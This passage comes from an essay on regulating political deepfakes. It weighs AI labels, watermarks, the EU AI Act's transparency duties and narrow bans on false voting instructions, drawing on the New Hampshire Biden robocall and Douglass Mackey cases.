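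The simpler label can also make readers doubt true headlines. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Readers rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Readers assumed that AI had done all the work, and the effect disappeared when the researchers explained that AI had only assisted a human writer.

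Labels may also make unlabelled fakes more believable. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe the false headlines without one. If voters learn to expect a label on every fake, they may be more likely to trust a forgery whose maker leaves it off.

Labels can also hurt the candidate who obeys the law. In 2024 Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed about 1,000 people advertisements for fictional candidates, with the labels that Michigan and Florida prescribe. Viewers thought worse of the candidate who had made a labelled advertisement. On attack advertisements, the label damaged the attacker and not the target. A label could likewise have hurt the Californian candidate with laryngitis who cloned his voice, and it might hurt a challenger who uses AI because she cannot afford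 a film crew.

Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some viewers who were warned that it was fake, and believed the warning, still relied on the confession when they judged the speaker's guilt. A label on Hale's confession would therefore give voters accurate information without fully protecting her. The experiment weakens the case for labels as a complete remedy, but informing voters can still be a good reason for a law, even if the law cannot control what they conclude.

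### Marks in the file

Stewart and Littau, in *The Right to Lie with AI?*, would rather have AI companies mark their products' output and online services use the marks to label it. A mark can be an attached record of which program made the file, or a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that software can detect. In text, a watermark can be a slight bias in the model's word choices.

Marking AI-generated images at the source avoids most of the faults of the Sedition Act, because the rule applies to every image a program makes, flattering or hostile, and nobody has to decide whether a political claim is true. But a mark must not expose a critic's identity. Jefferson and Madison wrote their protests against the Act anonymously, and an official who could trace each image to the person who made it could use the marks to find opponents.

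In practice, a screenshot usually removes an attached record, and someone who runs an AI model on their own computer may be able to turn off its marking. Platforms must also read the marks. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a notice inside the description. A missing mark therefore doesn't show whether a recording is real. If people came to assume that unmarked recordings were real, the system would make unmarked forgeries more convincing.

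### The European Union's duties

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the output, and requires people who use the systems professionally to tell viewers when they publish a deepfake. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. Reed Smith, a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of annual turnover.

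The European Commission (2026) explained the duties in guidelines published two weeks before the duties took effect. Viewers must be able to see or hear the notice without special tools, so a hidden mark is not enough. The duty to label applies even when no one intends to deceive. It also covers AI-written text that informs the public about politics and other matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most American laws do not cover such text. But the EU duty to label covers only professional use, so it would not normally apply to a private citizen who posts a joke about the prime minister.

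The European definition is broader than California's was in one respect. A deepfake must falsely appear "authentic or truthful", and the European Commission takes truthfulness to include whether the content is factually correct. It also requires publishers to consider children, older people and others who are easier to fool, if they are likely to see the item, rather than use an average viewer as the standard. A regulator could therefore have to judge both whether an item is factually correct and how a gullible viewer would understand it. But the consequence is much milder than under the Sedition Act, because the publisher may keep the item up with a label.

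Satire gets a lighter label that does not spoil the work, but only if viewers can plainly see that it is satire. Otherwise the ordinary label applies. The guidelines give the example of an altered image that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies. Under this rule, a national authority may still have to decide whether a joke about its own government is obvious.

According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, marks under the guidelines should record that content is artificial, not who created it. This answers the worry about anonymous critics. But broadcasters warned in June, in the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), that the draft definition of a deepfake would put labels on too much trustworthy journalism. If they are right, Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that accurate news would lose credibility.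 Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reported experts' warnings that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement.

The guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By 5 November, the Commission's official web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described them as adopted and offered 23 language versions. AI companies had begun to comply by then. In August, *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its model Claude. As of early December, the last marking deadline passed only days ago, so it is too soon to know whether European voters notice the difference.

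### The New Hampshire robocall

A narrow ban covers a particular deception, such as a false polling date or an impersonation, but not other political falsehoods. The fake Biden robocall of 2024 tested such laws.

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received a recorded call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It began with one of his favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", and claimed that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair who was helping a campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot. People complained to her, and the state attorney general's office announced the next day that the voice appeared to be artificial. Biden won the primary easily.

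Steve Kramer, the consultant who commissioned the call, paid $150 for the recording. He had recently worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden, but Phillips's campaign denied knowledge of the call. Kramer said he had acted alone and wanted to warn the country about AI.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) imposed its $6 million fine in September 2024 under a law against showing a false caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm. Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls, settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully. About two weeks after the primary, the FCC had also ruled that the existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial" voice cover AI-cloned voices. Neither rule requires a regulator to decide whether a political argument is true.

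New Hampshire charged Kramer under its laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Eleven counts of each went to a jury in June 2025, and each voter suppression count carried up to seven years in prison. Kramer's lawyers argued that the state's laws did not cover the call. They said the primary was a straw poll because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it, and that Biden was not a candidate because he had not put his name on the ballot. They also noted that the recording never gave his name.

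The jury acquitted Kramer on every count, which shows that a jury can disagree with prosecutors even when nobody disputes that a recording is fake. Jurors did not have to explain their verdict, so it does not show which argument persuaded them or whether they believed he meant well. The call was misleading because it suggested that a vote in January would use up a vote in November. It gave no false date or polling place, so a ban limited to false dates and polling places might also have missed it. A clearer law could forbid imitating a real person's voice to mislead voters about how voting works, whether or not that person is on the ballot.

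### Douglass Mackey's fake ballots

In November 2016 Douglass Mackey, who had about 58,000 Twitter followers under the name Ricky Vaughn, posted images with the false claim that Hillary Clinton's supporters could vote by text message. One showed a Black woman with a sign supporting Clinton, alongside instructions to avoid the queue and text "Hillary" to a five-digit number. Small print falsely stated that Clinton's campaign had paid for the image. Texts came in from at least 4,900 telephone numbers.

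This was a false statement about voting that anyone could check, and it needed no AI. But federal prosecutors had no law written for it, so in January 2021 they charged Mackey under an 1870 statute that Congress had passed to stop the Ku Klux Klan from terrorising Black citizens. It punishes people who conspire to injure others in the exercise of their constitutional rights. Mackey said he had not meant to trick anyone, but a Brooklyn jury convicted him in March 2023 and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

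A federal appeals court reversed Mackey's conviction in July 2025 and ordered his acquittal. The statute requires an agreement with others. Members of private online groups had discussed similar images, but the government had not proved that Mackey saw those messages or joined a plan. The court therefore did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the images. The case supports writing a specific law against false voting instructions, because prosecutors who lack one will stretch an older law to cover such cases.

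Michigan's Supreme Court showed in 2024 how to narrow such a law. Two conservative operatives had sent recorded calls to Detroit voters in 2020, falsely warning that police and debt collectors would use personal details from postal votes. The state charged them under a law against deterring voters by "corrupt means", a phrase broad enough to cover much campaigning. The court held that if speech was not otherwise punishable, the law could cover it only when the speaker lied about voting requirements or procedures to deter or influence voters.

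### Narrow bans in partisan hands

Officials can enforce a ban on false voting instructions without judging political opinions, but they can still abuse it by choosing whom to prosecute. Mackey's defenders pointed to Kristina Wong, a comedian who posted a video in 2016 telling Trump's supporters to vote by text or on the day after the election, and whom nobody prosecuted. The difference may be explained by the fact that she was openly a comedian, while Mackey's images imitated campaign material. But the government charged Mackey, a Trump supporter, two days after Biden took office and more than four years after the posts. The timing makes suspicion of favouritism understandable, though it does not prove it.

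New Hampshire offers a clearer warning, because within one month the state used its law against voter suppression on both an opinion about an election and a robocall with a cloned voice. Two weeks before the robocall, the national Democratic Party wrote that the state's unauthorised primary would be "meaningless". The office of the attorney general, a Republican governor's appointee, ordered the party to stop, saying that such statements violated the law. The office had a legitimate concern, because voters might have thought their ballots would not count. But "meaningless" was also a fair opinion of a contest for which the party planned to award no delegates.

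To limit that risk, a legislature could punish only false statements about listed facts, such as the date, place and permitted methods of voting. It could require proof that the speaker knew the statement was false and wanted people to act on it. A rule on impersonation could require an intent to pass the recording off as real. Prosecutors would still choose whom to charge, so the state should also publish the complaints it rejects. These limits would not make officials impartial, but they would leave them much less to decide than Timothy Pickering had.

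The table compares these options with a broad ban like California's AB 2839.

| Option | Official judge of truth | Vague harm | Protection of incumbents | Enforcement by interested parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ban | Courts decide what is authentic, and sometimes whether an accusation is true | Yes, such as harm to "electoral prospects" | Usually covers challengers too | Candidates, supporters or officials can bring cases |
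| Replies and fact-checks | None, unless the state forms a committee | None | Well-known politicians find it easier to be heard | No enforcement |
| Crowd-sourced notes | None; users rate the notes | None | None by rule | The platform's owner controls the system |
| Small label on paid AI advertisements | Officials decide only whether the sponsor used AI | None, if the use of AI is the only test | May cost challengers who rely on AI | Rivals can file complaints |
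| EU label on deepfakes | Regulators may judge truthfulness and whether satire is obvious | No proof of harm needed | None by rule | National authorities could favour their government |
| Hidden marks | None | None | None by rule | Regulators supervise AI companies, not speakers |
| Ban on false voting instructions | Courts check the voting rules | Little, if the law lists the facts | Protects voters | Prosecutors can choose whom to charge |
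| Ban on deceptive impersonation | Courts decide whether the person spoke | Little, if the law requires intent to pass off a fake as real | None, if it covers everyone | Prosecutors or the person imitated can choose targets |
| Robocall and caller ID rules | None for the message | Some, because the caller ID law refers to intent to cause harm | None by rule | The president appoints the FCC's members |
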